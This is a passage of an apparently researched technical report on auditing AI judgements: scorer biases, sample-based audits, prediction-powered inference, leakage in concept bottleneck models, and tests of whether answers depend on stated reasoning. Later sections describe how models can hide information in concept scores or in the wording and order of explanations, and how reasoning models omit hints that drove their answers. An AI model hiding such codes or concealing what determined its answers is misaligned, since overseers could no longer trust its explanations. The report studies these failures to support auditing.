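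A blunter remedy, *tempering*, multiplies the sum of log ratios by a number α between 0 and 1. *Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for overlapping or unreliable evidence, with α learned from cases whose outcome is known, such as code that passed or failed its tests. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tried it on 80 forecasting questions. A model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be if the answer were yes, and then if it were no. The evidence was the log of the ratio of the two ratings.

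The best α ranged from 0 to 0.35, depending on how much context the model received, and α = 0 means ignoring the search results. On an accuracy index where guessing scores 50 and perfection 100, the best version scored 65.7, compared with 63.1 for the prior alone and 70.4 for a model that revised its own probability as it read. When Murphy asked the model for the log ratio directly, the answers were too large and often had the wrong sign. The test was small, and Murphy chose α on the same questions, which, if anything, raised the explicit method's score. So a system with a visible sum gives an auditor more to check, but it may be less accurate than one without. LEAP's better results suggest that accuracy depends heavily on how engineers elicit the scores and remove duplicates.

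Tempering does not remove bias either. With α = 0.35, a bias of 5 nats shrinks to 1.75, but the real evidence shrinks in the same proportion, so a sum that favoured the wrong theory before tempering still favours it afterwards.

### Measured biases of language-model scorers

A bias of 0.05 nats per note is realistic. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Qwen3 moved an average of 1.01 nats towards the truth about scientific hypotheses after seeing 16 pieces of evidence, while Claude Opus 5 moved 0.32. That is a difference of about 0.04 nats per item, though the results don't show which model valued the evidence correctly. If the gap kept growing at that rate, the models' odds would differ by a factor of about 73 after 100 items.

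Some errors are errors of scale. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models with an ideal observer who is told how common one of two answers is. Models without post-training shifted their log odds in the right direction, but by only 6–51% of the ideal amount. After post-training, the models gave more extreme log odds in general. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), nine models received new evidence about an arithmetic answer and weighted their earlier log probabilities by 0.20 to 0.65, instead of the 1 that Bayes' rule requires. If a model did this with every new case note, the first of ten notes would end up with only 2% of its proper influence, even at a weight of 0.65. Adding up the notes' scores outside the network avoids this particular error.

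At the other extreme, a model may treat one piece of evidence as conclusive. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeats a psychology experiment on how people update their beliefs. In one part, 99.0% of the likelihood ratios from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and 95.6% of those from Claude were infinite. A ratio is infinite when the model gives the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses, and one such score outweighs any number of other notes.

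Errors in the same direction are the most dangerous for a long sum, and a prompt can introduce them. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a judge that accepts or rejects answers after seeing a few worked examples. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge became too lenient, and measured accuracy on one benchmark rose by 26.8 percentage points even though the answers had not changed. An equal skew towards rejection had no such effect, so mixing prompts with opposite skews would not cancel the error. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the judge remained unreliable on individual answers.

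How engineers extract a likelihood also matters. The probability of a text is a product over its words, so longer texts get lower scores. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that dividing the log probability by the length replaces this bias with one that depends on how the model splits words into pieces. In a likelihood ratio, both theories are scored on the same note, so most of the length effect cancels without any division. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) takes such a ratio, between the probability of a text under two opposite conditions, but still divides by length and then averages over five pairs of paraphrases. This may work well for judging one statement, but dividing by length would be a serious mistake when adding up case notes, because it would reduce the contribution of a note with 50 word pieces from 2 nats to 0.04.

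### Checking a random sample of the scores

An auditor who cannot recheck every score can recheck a random sample. Say the system has scored n notes and reports log odds of M nats in favour of the water. The auditor draws m notes at random, obtains a trusted reference score for each, and subtracts it from the network's score. The average difference, multiplied by n, estimates the total error. If the differences have standard deviation s, the estimate has a 95% uncertainty of plus or minus

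1.96 n s √(1/m − 1/n)

This falls to zero when the auditor has checked every note. The errors would have to total at least M to account for the whole lead, so the uncertainty should be no larger than M. Solving for m gives

m₀ = (1.96 s n / M)²

m = m₀ / (1 + m₀/n)

The second line corrects for drawing from a finite set of notes. For 1,000 notes and s = 0.5:

| Lead M, in nats | Lead per note | m₀ | Notes to check | Notes to check for half the uncertainty |
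|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 24 | 24 | 88 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 2,401 | 706 | 906 |

Even a lead of 20 nats, which means odds of almost 500 million to one, could come from an average error of 0.02 nats per note. To rule that out, the auditor has to check most of the notes. In the original example, which has three notes and a lead of 0.88 nats, the formula requires the auditor to check all three.

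The smaller samples are bare minimums. With 24 notes, the uncertainty is as large as the lead, so even an unbiased network would fail the audit about half the time, whenever chance made its errors appear to favour the water. With 88 notes, an unbiased network would pass about 97.5% of the time.

The auditor must draw the sample after the system has fixed its scores, so that nobody can take special care over the notes in it. If the sample is random, the errors don't have to be independent of one another. A network that overrates every mention of tap water will also do so in the sample.

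Rare, huge errors are harder to catch. One note with an error of 300 nats would overturn a lead of 200 nats, and there is a 97.6% chance that a random sample of 24 notes out of 1,000 would not include it. Engineers can prevent such large errors by capping the scores. For example, Murphy's ratings from 0 to 10, with 0.5 added to each, keep every log ratio within about 3 nats. The auditor also has to estimate s, perhaps from a pilot sample, and should repeat the calculation for each rival theory that matters.

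The reference scores must be right on average. A bias of 0.05 nats per note puts the estimate for 1,000 notes off by 50 nats, and a larger sample will not reveal the bias. When notes overlap, each reference score should take the earlier notes into account. Otherwise the auditor could confirm every score and still miss the double counting.

Good references are hard to find because nobody observes a likelihood ratio. A laboratory may establish that water caused an earlier outbreak, but that doesn't show how much evidence any one note provided. With records of many outbreaks, an auditor could count how often patients mention tap water in outbreaks caused by water and in those caused by food. For some theories, engineers can calculate the likelihood independently, as with the hydraulic map. Expert panels could also provide references, though experts have their own biases.

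Auditors can also compare a model's scores with a published scoring rule. Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, used a rule that adds up points for eight findings to rate a patient's risk of a blood clot in the lung. Claude Opus 4.8 gave each finding exactly the published number of points. But when it rated all 384 possible combinations of findings as low, intermediate or high risk, it agreed with the rule only 41.7% of the time, and nearly all the ratings that disagreed were too low. When the prompt listed only the findings that were present, agreement rose to 62.6%. These figures measure agreement with the rule, not medical accuracy, because the rule itself can be wrong about a patient. Still, the model could state the right weights and then fail to apply them, and an auditor who read only the stated weights would have missed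 this.

### Correcting a machine judge with a few trusted labels

Having estimated the average error, an auditor can subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method for combining many machine predictions with a small set of trusted labels. For an average, the estimate is

average machine judgement on the large set − average of (machine judgement − trusted label) on the small set

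Suppose a health agency wants to know what share of 10,000 case notes describe a patient who drank tap water, and a model's labels give 70%. Experts read another 200 notes, chosen at random from the same source, and find that the model wrongly labeled 30 as yes and 6 as no. The model therefore overcounted by 24 notes, or 12% of the sample. Subtracting this error gives a corrected share of 58%, with a 95% margin of error of about 5.7 percentage points. The experts' 200 labels alone would give a margin of about 6.8 points.

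Prediction-powered inference gives valid intervals however bad the judge model is, because a bad judge only makes them wider. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that it has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen estimator, an older correction from epidemiology that first estimates how often the judge misses a true yes and how often it misses a true no. An extension, *PPI++* (2023), adjusts how much the estimate relies on the judge, and can ignore its judgements entirely when they are useless.

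The guarantee fails if the model has trained on the same labels that the auditor uses to correct it. Its errors then look too small and the intervals are too narrow, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) offers a version for cases where the same labels must be used for both training and correction. Very small samples are also a problem, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 labels. In its simulations of 2,046 scenarios for each of nine tests, the corrected tests kept their intended false positive rate, while uncorrected tests did not.

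The savings in expert time can be modest. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction of this kind can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

An uncertainty of a few percentage points is acceptable for a benchmark score, but the error in a posterior's log odds is the average error per note multiplied by the number of notes. With 1,000 notes and s = 0.5, an auditor who wanted the log odds to within one nat would have to check 999 of them. A sample can confirm which theory is ahead when the lead per note is large, but it cannot distinguish a probability of 0.7 from one of 0.5, because their log odds differ by only 0.85 nats.

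## Hidden information in layers labelled with human concepts

Checking a sample of scores can reveal errors in the network's numbers, but it can't reveal whether a nominally readable layer carries information beyond what its labels mean. This extra information is called *leakage*. Researchers have studied it mostly in *concept bottleneck models*, simpler systems that usually classify images.

In a concept bottleneck model, a *concept encoder* scores an image on a fixed list of concepts, such as "has wings" or "black bill". A *label predictor* then predicts a label, such as the species of bird, from these scores alone. A person should therefore be able to compare the scores with the image, correct any that are wrong, and get a better label. The concepts have much the same role as the written statements in a Scientist AI, except that people fix the list in advance.

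Koh and colleagues, who gave these models their current form in 2020, described several ways to train them. In *independent* training, the encoder learns to predict the true concepts, and the label predictor separately learns to get from the true concepts to the label. In *joint* training, both parts learn together by minimising

λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the label)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. The models also differ in what they pass to the label predictor. A *hard* model passes a yes or no for each concept, a *soft* model passes a probability, and a *logit* model passes the log odds.

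### How a correct concept can hide a species

Suppose that a soft model sorts photographs of crows, gulls, cats and dogs, and that its only concept is "has wings". This concept cannot separate crows from gulls. But joint training rewards the encoder for anything that improves the label, and the encoder ends up giving every crow a score of 0.91 and every gull 0.97. A person reads both scores as "has wings", which is correct, so the concept is 100% accurate. The label predictor can still separate the two birds, for instance with

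log odds of gull over crow = 100 × (score − 0.94)

At 0.91 this is −3, which means odds of about 20 to 1 for a crow, and at 0.97 it is +3, which means about the same odds for a gull.

Now a user looks at a photograph of a crow and confirms that it has wings by setting the score to 1. The log odds rise to 6, so the model wrongly favours a gull by about 400 to 1.

Hidden information in concept scores could cause harm in medicine. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. Training can encode information about the spread in the score for the grade. A clinician who corrected the grade would then overwrite that information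 without knowing it was there.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) traces the discovery of leakage to two papers from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence a network's output, to show that an encoder can predict a concept accurately even when it relies on features that aren't specific to that concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous scores let a label predictor use information about other concepts or about the label. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues proposed a separate channel for information the concept list leaves out. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports that all three groups found leakage where the true concepts do not fully determine the label, as is usual in practice.

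### Measuring leakage

The current measures use *mutual information*. I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. H(B) is the total uncertainty about B. For each concept, Parisini and colleagues define *concept-task leakage* as

CTL = [ I(predicted concept; label) − I(true concept; label) ] / H(label)

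and set it to zero if the difference is negative. With four equally common animals, H(label) is 2 bits. Knowing whether an animal really has wings provides 1 bit. If cats and dogs all score 0.05, the model's score separates crows, gulls and a group of cats and dogs, which provides 1.5 bits. The leakage is (1.5 − 1)/2, or 0.25. For a model with many concepts, the researchers take the average.

*Inter-concept leakage* (ICL) is a similar comparison between pairs of concepts. It is positive if two predicted concepts share more information than the two true concepts do, for example because the score for "black bill" also depends on wing shape.

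Leakage may not show up in accuracy figures at all. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on computer-generated images of coloured shapes, with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. Both had concept and label accuracies of 1.000. The researchers then replaced every predicted concept with its true value. The first model's label accuracy did not fall, but the second's was 67.4 percentage points below that of a label predictor trained on the true concepts. The second model was also leakier by both CTL and ICL. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. CTL is therefore a useful warning sign, but it does not precisely predict how correcting concepts will affect accuracy.

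In the same experiments, leakage grew when λ was small and when the scores had a richer format than a yes-or-no concept needs. It was also higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed concepts from the list, and in 7 of 9 when the label predictor was a simple weighted sum but the true rule was not. This last result matters for auditing because engineers often choose a simple label predictor so that people can follow it. If the predictor is too simple for the task, training tends to move the missing computation into the concept scores, where nobody can see it.

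Makonnen and colleagues measure leakage for all the concepts at once, as

I(label; predicted concepts | true concepts) = H(label | true concepts) − H(label | true and predicted concepts)

An auditor estimates the leakage by training two classifiers to predict the label, one from the true concepts alone and the other from the true and predicted concepts together. The leakage is the improvement in log score from the first classifier to the second. In the animal example, the true concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the label, and adding the predicted concept's score reduces this to 0.5 bits on average, so the leakage is 0.5 bits.

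The researchers tested the measure on artificial data with 30 controlled levels of information leakage. The estimates generally rose and fell with the true amount, but they depended heavily on the choice of classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. Random forests often produced negative estimates, although the true quantity cannot be negative. The researchers did not test the measure on real systems, and their only trial with a trained model was small and also used artificial data.

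The two measures can disagree. For a single concept,

I(predicted; label) − I(true; label) = I(label; predicted | true) − I(label; true | predicted)

The left side is CTL before scaling. The right side is the information that leaked in minus the information that the encoder lost by getting the concept wrong, and the two can cancel. For example, suppose an encoder's score for "has wings" is 0.9 for gulls and dogs and 0.1 for crows and cats. This score provides 1 bit about the label, exactly as much as the true concept, so CTL is zero. But the measure of Makonnen and colleagues gives 1 bit, because the score and the true concept together identify every animal. An auditor would notice the problem here anyway, since the concept is right only half the time, but the example shows why concept accuracy needs to be checked alongside CTL.

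CTL and ICL also examine concepts only singly or in pairs. Suppose the last digit of one score is odd or even at random, and the last digit of another score matches it for gulls and differs for crows. Neither score alone gives any information about the species or the other score, so both measures miss the code. A measure that uses all the scores together could find it if the auditor's classifier can learn the pattern. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a code, but training that penalises high CTL and ICL might.

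All these measures require the true concepts, but real datasets record them imperfectly. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept-based models and found that 72 used the same collection of 11,788 bird photographs, in which some concept labels are wrong or missing. If annotators overlooked the wings in some pictures but the encoder detected them, the encoder's score would provide more information about the species than the recorded concept does, and an auditor could mistake this for leakage.

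### Why accurate concepts do not make a bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the training objective. The objective rewards each score for containing all the information about its concept, but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. In the worst case, a score could encode the whole image and still predict its concept perfectly. The encoder satisfies the objective completely with scores of 0.91 and 0.97.

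They therefore add a third term, with weight γ, that penalizes information in a score that the concept cannot account for. For yes-or-no concepts, each score should be near 3 if the concept is present and near −3 if it is absent, and the penalty is the squared distance from that target. The crows' 0.91 and the gulls' 0.97 are about 2.31 and 3.48 as log odds, so their penalties are 0.47 and 0.23. Both penalties are zero only if the two species have the same score of 3. The model also adds random noise to each score, which makes small remaining differences hard to use.

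To test this, the researchers left some attributes off the concept list and trained classifiers to recover them from the concept layer. The table shows how much the layer reduced uncertainty about omitted attributes that were relevant to the label, beyond what the listed concepts revealed.

| Dataset | Hidden information, ordinary model | Hidden information, strict penalty | Label accuracy, ordinary model | Label accuracy, strict penalty |
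|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (coloured shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

In the first two datasets, the listed concepts provide little information about the label, which is the object's shape. The ordinary models still predicted the label nearly perfectly, so most of their accuracy must have come from information that was not on the list. Explaining the models' answers with the listed concepts would therefore have been wrong about why they succeeded. Concept accuracy did not reveal this, because it was 100% with and without the penalty.

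The ordinary models also kept information that was useless for the label. On Shapes3D, the concept layer removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the object's orientation, and even a weak penalty reduced that figure to zero. Useful information was harder to remove from real photographs. On CIFAR-10, the strict penalty lowered the hidden information by less than one percentage point. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing it completely is still difficult for such varied images.

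### Two tests from 2026

Skirzyński and colleagues built an artificial task whose true rule they knew. A model classifies pictures of cartoon robots as "Glorps" or "Drents", and the correct label depends on physical features such as the shape of the robot's feet. The training pictures contained only six of the ten types of feet, and the models learned a concept for each of those six, so they had no concept for the feet of 40% of the test robots.

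The researchers compared an ordinary concept bottleneck model with three alternatives. A *concept embedding model* (CEM) represents each concept by a vector instead of one number. ProbCBM represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors. ECBM learns to detect concepts and predict the label together, using a shared encoding of the image. The last column below shows a test in which the researchers "corrected" each model with its own answers. For example, if a model gave "has knees" a probability of 0.8, they entered "has knees" as true.

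| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy after receiving its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 points |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 points |

ECBM has by far the lowest leakage, but its concepts are not the cleanest in any useful sense, because it predicts the label from the image without using them until someone intervenes. A leakage score near zero can therefore mean either that the concepts contain no extra information or that the prediction bypasses them. In the own-answer test, an intervention forces ECBM to predict from its concepts, and its accuracy drops by six points, which reveals the bypass.

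In the ordinary model, by contrast, the scores contained some extra information, but rounding them to yes or no changed nothing, so the label predictor apparently didn't use it. Leakage scores measure how much extra information a layer contains, not whether it affects the answer, which is mostly what an auditor wants to know. The leakage figures come from a single training run, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The changes in accuracy are averages over ten runs and apply only to the robots on which the researchers intervened.

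They also tested a *label-free* model, in which the concept scores come from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, instead of from human annotations. When a language model wrote the list of concepts, accuracy fell by 7.8 points whether the user gave the label-free model its own answers or the correct ones. The loss therefore came from replacing the exact scores, regardless of the user's answers.

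A more drastic test is to make the concepts meaningless and see whether the model still works. In November 2026, Park did this in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* with CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in 100 categories. Park shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a whale might receive the concepts of a tractor, and then retrained each model. The shuffled labels have the same overall statistics but carry no information about the images they are assigned to. A model whose answers depend on the meaning of its concepts should therefore be right 1% of the time, by chance.

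A hard model and Park's own model, which is also hard, each scored 1.0%. A stochastic model, which allows for correlations between concepts, scored 5.0%. The label-free model scored 65.3%, compared with 64.8% when its concepts were correct. Its 892 concepts are continuous numbers computed from a photograph, and they can evidently identify the subject whatever people call them. When Park gave the models the true value of every concept, accuracy rose for the other three and fell sharply for the label-free model.

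The shuffled-label test should catch a bypass like ECBM's, which CTL misses, because a model that predicts from the image does not need meaningful concepts. But the test requires retraining, so an outside auditor would need the training data and a lot of computing power. The result would also describe the design and training method, not the particular model in use. A model with correct concepts might rely on their meaning even though its design doesn't force it to. This seems unlikely for the label-free model, given how badly it responded to true concepts.

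### Remedies and their cost

Hard concepts are the simplest remedy, because they turn both 0.91 and 0.97 into the same yes. When the concept list is long, they reduce accuracy only slightly. In Park's main experiments, the hard model labelled 67.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 67.5% for the soft model, and 38.0% of the CIFAR-100 images, compared with 39.3%. Park's own model outperformed both, with 72.4% on the birds. It groups common combinations of concepts, so that evidence of a black crown also raises the probability of a black throat. But when the list is short, hard concepts can greatly reduce accuracy. In the MPI3D experiment by Almudévar and colleagues, two models that pass hard concepts to the label predictor scored only 24.2%, about the same as the model with the strict penalty.

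Researchers disagree on whether hard concepts remove leakage entirely. Parisini and colleagues treat hard models with independent training as free of leakage by definition. Makonnen and colleagues cite Mahinpei's finding that hard concepts leak too, though less. The training method could explain the difference. With independent training, the encoder receives no signal from the label, so nothing pushes it to encode the label. With joint training, an encoder could in principle learn to encode the label by outputting wrong values for a few concepts.

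Such a code would be hard to notice in an average. Identifying one of 200 bird species takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, so eight yes-or-no concepts are enough. If a model used 8 of 112 concepts in this way, those eight would be right about half the time. Even so, if the other 104 were always right, average concept accuracy would be

(104 + 8 × 0.5) / 112 = 96.4%

which is about as accurate as the real models in these experiments. An auditor who looked at each concept separately would find the eight bad ones at once. Park's hard model evidently learned no such code, because it performed at chance with shuffled labels.

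The penalty proposed by Almudévar and colleagues offers an adjustable trade-off between hidden information and accuracy. A *side channel* instead carries the information that the named concepts lack, so the model does not need to encode it in them. Havasi and colleagues proposed a hard side channel, made of extra yes-or-no values without names. This lets an auditor limit how much information bypasses the concepts, because three such values can carry at most three bits and distinguish at most eight cases. A continuous side channel has no such limit, and Parisini and colleagues warn that a model may come to depend on it so heavily that the concepts have little or no effect on its predictions.

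### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that most papers are wrong to treat leakage as a defect to remove, because concept lists in practice are almost always incomplete. If a list has no concept for scales, a model that uses only the list will have trouble recognising reptiles. Its explanations will be faithful to its reasoning, but many of its answers will be wrong. People who need accurate answers will then choose an ordinary neural network, which offers no concepts to inspect or correct.

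Espinosa Zarlenga calls the alternative *benign leakage*, which must meet two conditions. The extra part of the representation must contain any information about the label that is in the image but not in the concepts. The information about each concept must also stay in the component that a user changes when correcting that concept. In the crow example, the second condition fails because confirming the wings also overwrites the code for the species.

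To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that measures the model's error on the label when every concept is set to its true value. A model that depends on slight variations in the concept scores will do badly on this term, so training pushes the extra information elsewhere. For one type of model, the term increased training time by only about 10%.

The main experiment used the bird photographs with 22 concepts. A model with independent training, which hardly leaks, identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model, which added 500 unnamed numbers to the concepts as a side channel, identified 73.3%. The two models detected the concepts almost equally well, and the hybrid's accuracy rose when users corrected its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid shared 4.31 of the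 five with the non-leaky model. Two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the extra term shared only 2.01. By the usual tests of interpretability, then, the hybrid was as good as the non-leaky model.

This is a strong argument against judging a model by its leakage score alone, and it refutes the claim that leakage always spoils corrections. For auditing, though, the comparison of weights leaves out the number of inputs. If every input is 1, five inputs with a weight of 2 can shift a total by 10, while 500 inputs with a weight of 0.1 can shift it by 50. The list of top concepts may therefore be the same in both models even if the unnamed numbers determine many of the answers. The two models have the same 22 concepts, so the hybrid's advantage of 25.7 percentage points presumably comes from the unnamed numbers.

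Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage cannot fully explain the label either if its list of concepts is incomplete. This is reasonable for a birdwatcher, who can look at the photograph again. It is less convincing for a guardrail, whose users need to know whether the stated grounds support a particular probability. Even for a guardrail, a visible side channel of unnamed numbers is better than leakage inside the named concepts, because an auditor can replace those numbers with their averages and count how many answers change.

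### From concept scores to sentences

Some software already uses language models as concept bottleneck models. Skirzyński and colleagues describe *typed decision models*, in which a language model answers a fixed set of questions, with a probability for each possible answer. A rule then turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an AI agent may take its next step. The questions are the concepts, so an auditor who knows the true answers for a set of test cases could apply the leakage measures directly.

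A Scientist AI writes its own statements. These are discrete, like hard concepts, so their wording has no small numerical differences, such as that between 0.91 and 0.97, in which to hide information. The probabilities attached to the statements are continuous, but an explicit average limits what anyone could hide in them. In the outbreak example, where the household's risk was 0.35 with a burst main and 0.15 without, raising the probability of a burst from 0.40 to 0.43 changes the answer by only 0.03 × (0.35 − 0.15), or 0.006. In the bird model, by contrast, a change of 0.06 in a score reversed the odds from 20 to 1 for a crow to 20 to 1 for a gull, because the trained predictor could amplify it.

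The wording and order of statements, however, can hide far more information than a short list of concepts. The 22 bird concepts can carry at most 22 bits. Ten statements can appear in 3,628,800 different orders, which is enough for almost 22 bits without changing a word. If a 300-word explanation also offers a choice between two equally good wordings every ten words, that adds 30 bits, or about a billion versions. Paraphrasing and reordering can also leave every statement true, whereas a code hidden in hard concepts makes some of them wrong, and an auditor can notice the errors.

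A code hidden in the wording of statements could affect an answer only if the network that writes the statements and the network that uses them shared it. Training could unintentionally encourage this. In the 2025 plan for the Scientist AI, statements are meant to reduce the uncertainty of the quick answer, and a statement could do that through its meaning or its wording. The experiments with images don't show how often this would happen. Training the two networks separately would weaken the incentive to share a code, as it does for concept encoders.

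The measures are harder to apply to free text. CTL compares a predicted concept with the true one, but there is no reference for how much information a sentence's wording should carry. The closest equivalent would be the information the wording gives about the answer once the meaning is fixed, which an auditor would have to estimate by changing the text, for example by paraphrasing it. A developer could also adapt the shuffled-label test by retraining a small copy of the system with statements from other questions. If the copy still answered well, its answers would not depend on what the statements mean. That could easily happen if the network also receives the case notes as input, since it would then have a bypass like ECBM's, and measuring leakage in the statements would not reveal that bypass.

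## Testing whether the answer depends on the stated theory

In LawZero's March 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues say the Scientist AI's design prevents the network from bypassing the written theory. They describe the Explainer's statements as an "information bottleneck" that forces predictions to pass through a causal model people can inspect.

In a strict bottleneck, the notes can affect the answer only through the written theory. *CASE* (2026) defines faithful reasoning in language models this way. If z stands for what the statements assert and Q for the network's probabilities, a strict bottleneck would compute the household's risk as

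Σ Q(z | notes) × Q(case | z)

An ordinary average over the statements is

Σ Q(z | notes) × Q(case | z, notes)

Here the network receives the notes again when it makes the final prediction. The average in the July 2026 design appears to be of this second kind, because its target is the full posterior, and a strict bottleneck would lose any relevant facts in the notes that no statement mentions.

The July design also lets the Predictor answer directly, without producing statements that people can read. Bengio and colleagues use the same symbol for a direct answer and an averaged one, and don't specify which the Predictor should use. Engineers could prevent direct answers by having the surrounding code reject any answer that comes without statements, but this would slow down a guardrail that has to check every action of a fast agent.

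### Four edits to a theory

An auditor can test whether the answer depends on a theory by changing the text and asking again. Suppose the system has proposed this theory about the household:

- The town's water supply caused the outbreak.
- The household's street is on the contaminated main.

Suppose that if the water is to blame, the household's risk is 0.50 on the contaminated main and 0.10 elsewhere. Half the streets are on that main, so the average is 0.30, as before. The risk is still 0.05 if the food is to blame, and 0.23 if nobody specifies a theory. When the officer tells the network to assume both that the water is to blame and that the household is on the contaminated main, it should return 0.50. The officer then makes four edits, one at a time.

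| Edit | New text | Correct answer | Wrong response | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the theory | None | 0.23 | 0.50 | The 0.50 came from somewhere else, such as the notes |
| Replace it with a rival | "Food from the market caused the outbreak" | 0.05 | 0.50 | The network gives the same answer whatever the theory |
| Negate one statement | "The household's street is not on the contaminated main" | 0.10 | 0.50 | The statement has no effect, or the network missed the "not" |
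| Paraphrase | "Tap water made people ill, and the bad pipe serves this household's street" | 0.50 | 0.35 | The wording affects the answer apart from its meaning |

Responses can also be partly right. If the answer falls only to 0.32 when the officer substitutes the food theory, it has moved 0.18 of the required 0.45, or 40%.

Deletion is the weakest of these tests. If the notes alone made both statements 99% certain, removing the statements should hardly change the answer, even in a system that relies on them. Replacement and negation avoid this problem because they change the assumptions given to the network. Paraphrasing mainly serves as a control. A network whose answer falls after any edit would appear to respond correctly to negation, but its answer would also fall after a paraphrase, which preserves the meaning. Bengio and colleagues recommend testing the Predictor with paraphrases,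 translations, contradictions and entailments.

### Edits with a known correct answer

In a real outbreak, the officer would usually know which way an edit should move the answer but not how far, because figures such as 0.10 would come from the network. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate text into the answer. In one task, a language model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric items true or false, and the grade is their weighted sum. If the researchers flip an item, only one new grade is correct. The other tasks used sub-questions about a factual claim, a query on a table, and a step-by-step trace of a computer program.

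The researchers tested 12 open-weight models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. They measured how often a model's answer matched its own intermediate text, and how often it matched both before and after the text was edited. On three of the four tasks, the rate of matching both times was 18 to 23 percentage points lower on average. For fact-checking, the rate fell from 72% to about 49%. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an answer that matched its own program trace 74% of the time, but it matched both the original and the edited trace only 16% of the time. It had apparently worked out the answer from the program, which was still in the prompt. Greater ability helped on the chemistry task, where a model needs the rubric to find the grade, but on the programming task it seems to have made it easier for models to answer without using the text.

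The models also responded more reliably to edits that introduced an error than to edits that corrected one. This matters for a health officer, who would mostly want to correct mistakes.

When the models instead had to pass the text to an external program that computed the answer, most of the gap disappeared. Firmer instructions to follow the edited text helped much less. For a Scientist AI, this is a good reason to leave the averaging to ordinary code. But code guarantees only that the average follows from the numbers it receives. The network still has to produce the 0.50 and the 0.10, and the notes may be in its input when it does.

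Models also depend more on their written steps when the task is harder. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied *chains of thought*, the reasoning that language models write before they answer. They altered one step, for example by changing a number or negating a fact, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on harder reasoning problems. They used different kinds of edit for the mathematics questions than for the others, but this explains little of the difference, because changing a number led to a wrong answer about 16 times as often in difficult arithmetic as in school mathematics.

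On the easy questions, the model usually went on to the right answer without mentioning the error, so the altered step had almost no effect. This result is harder to interpret than the outbreak test, because a model that finds a false step in its reasoning ought to correct it. An auditor can remove the ambiguity by presenting each edit as a supposition, as in "suppose that the food caused the outbreak". The results also suggest testing with questions as hard as those the system will face in use, since easy ones could make useful statements appear to have no effect.

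### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

These experiments change the text and look for an effect on the answer, while others change something that affects the answer and check whether the text mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models biased towards wrong answers wrote detailed justifications for them, and Lanham and colleagues found that models could make a mistake in their reasoning and correct it without saying so. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites both as evidence that written reasoning can omit what determined an answer.

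*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) extended this work to models trained to reason at length. The study added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint changed the answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models that learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its answers, mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

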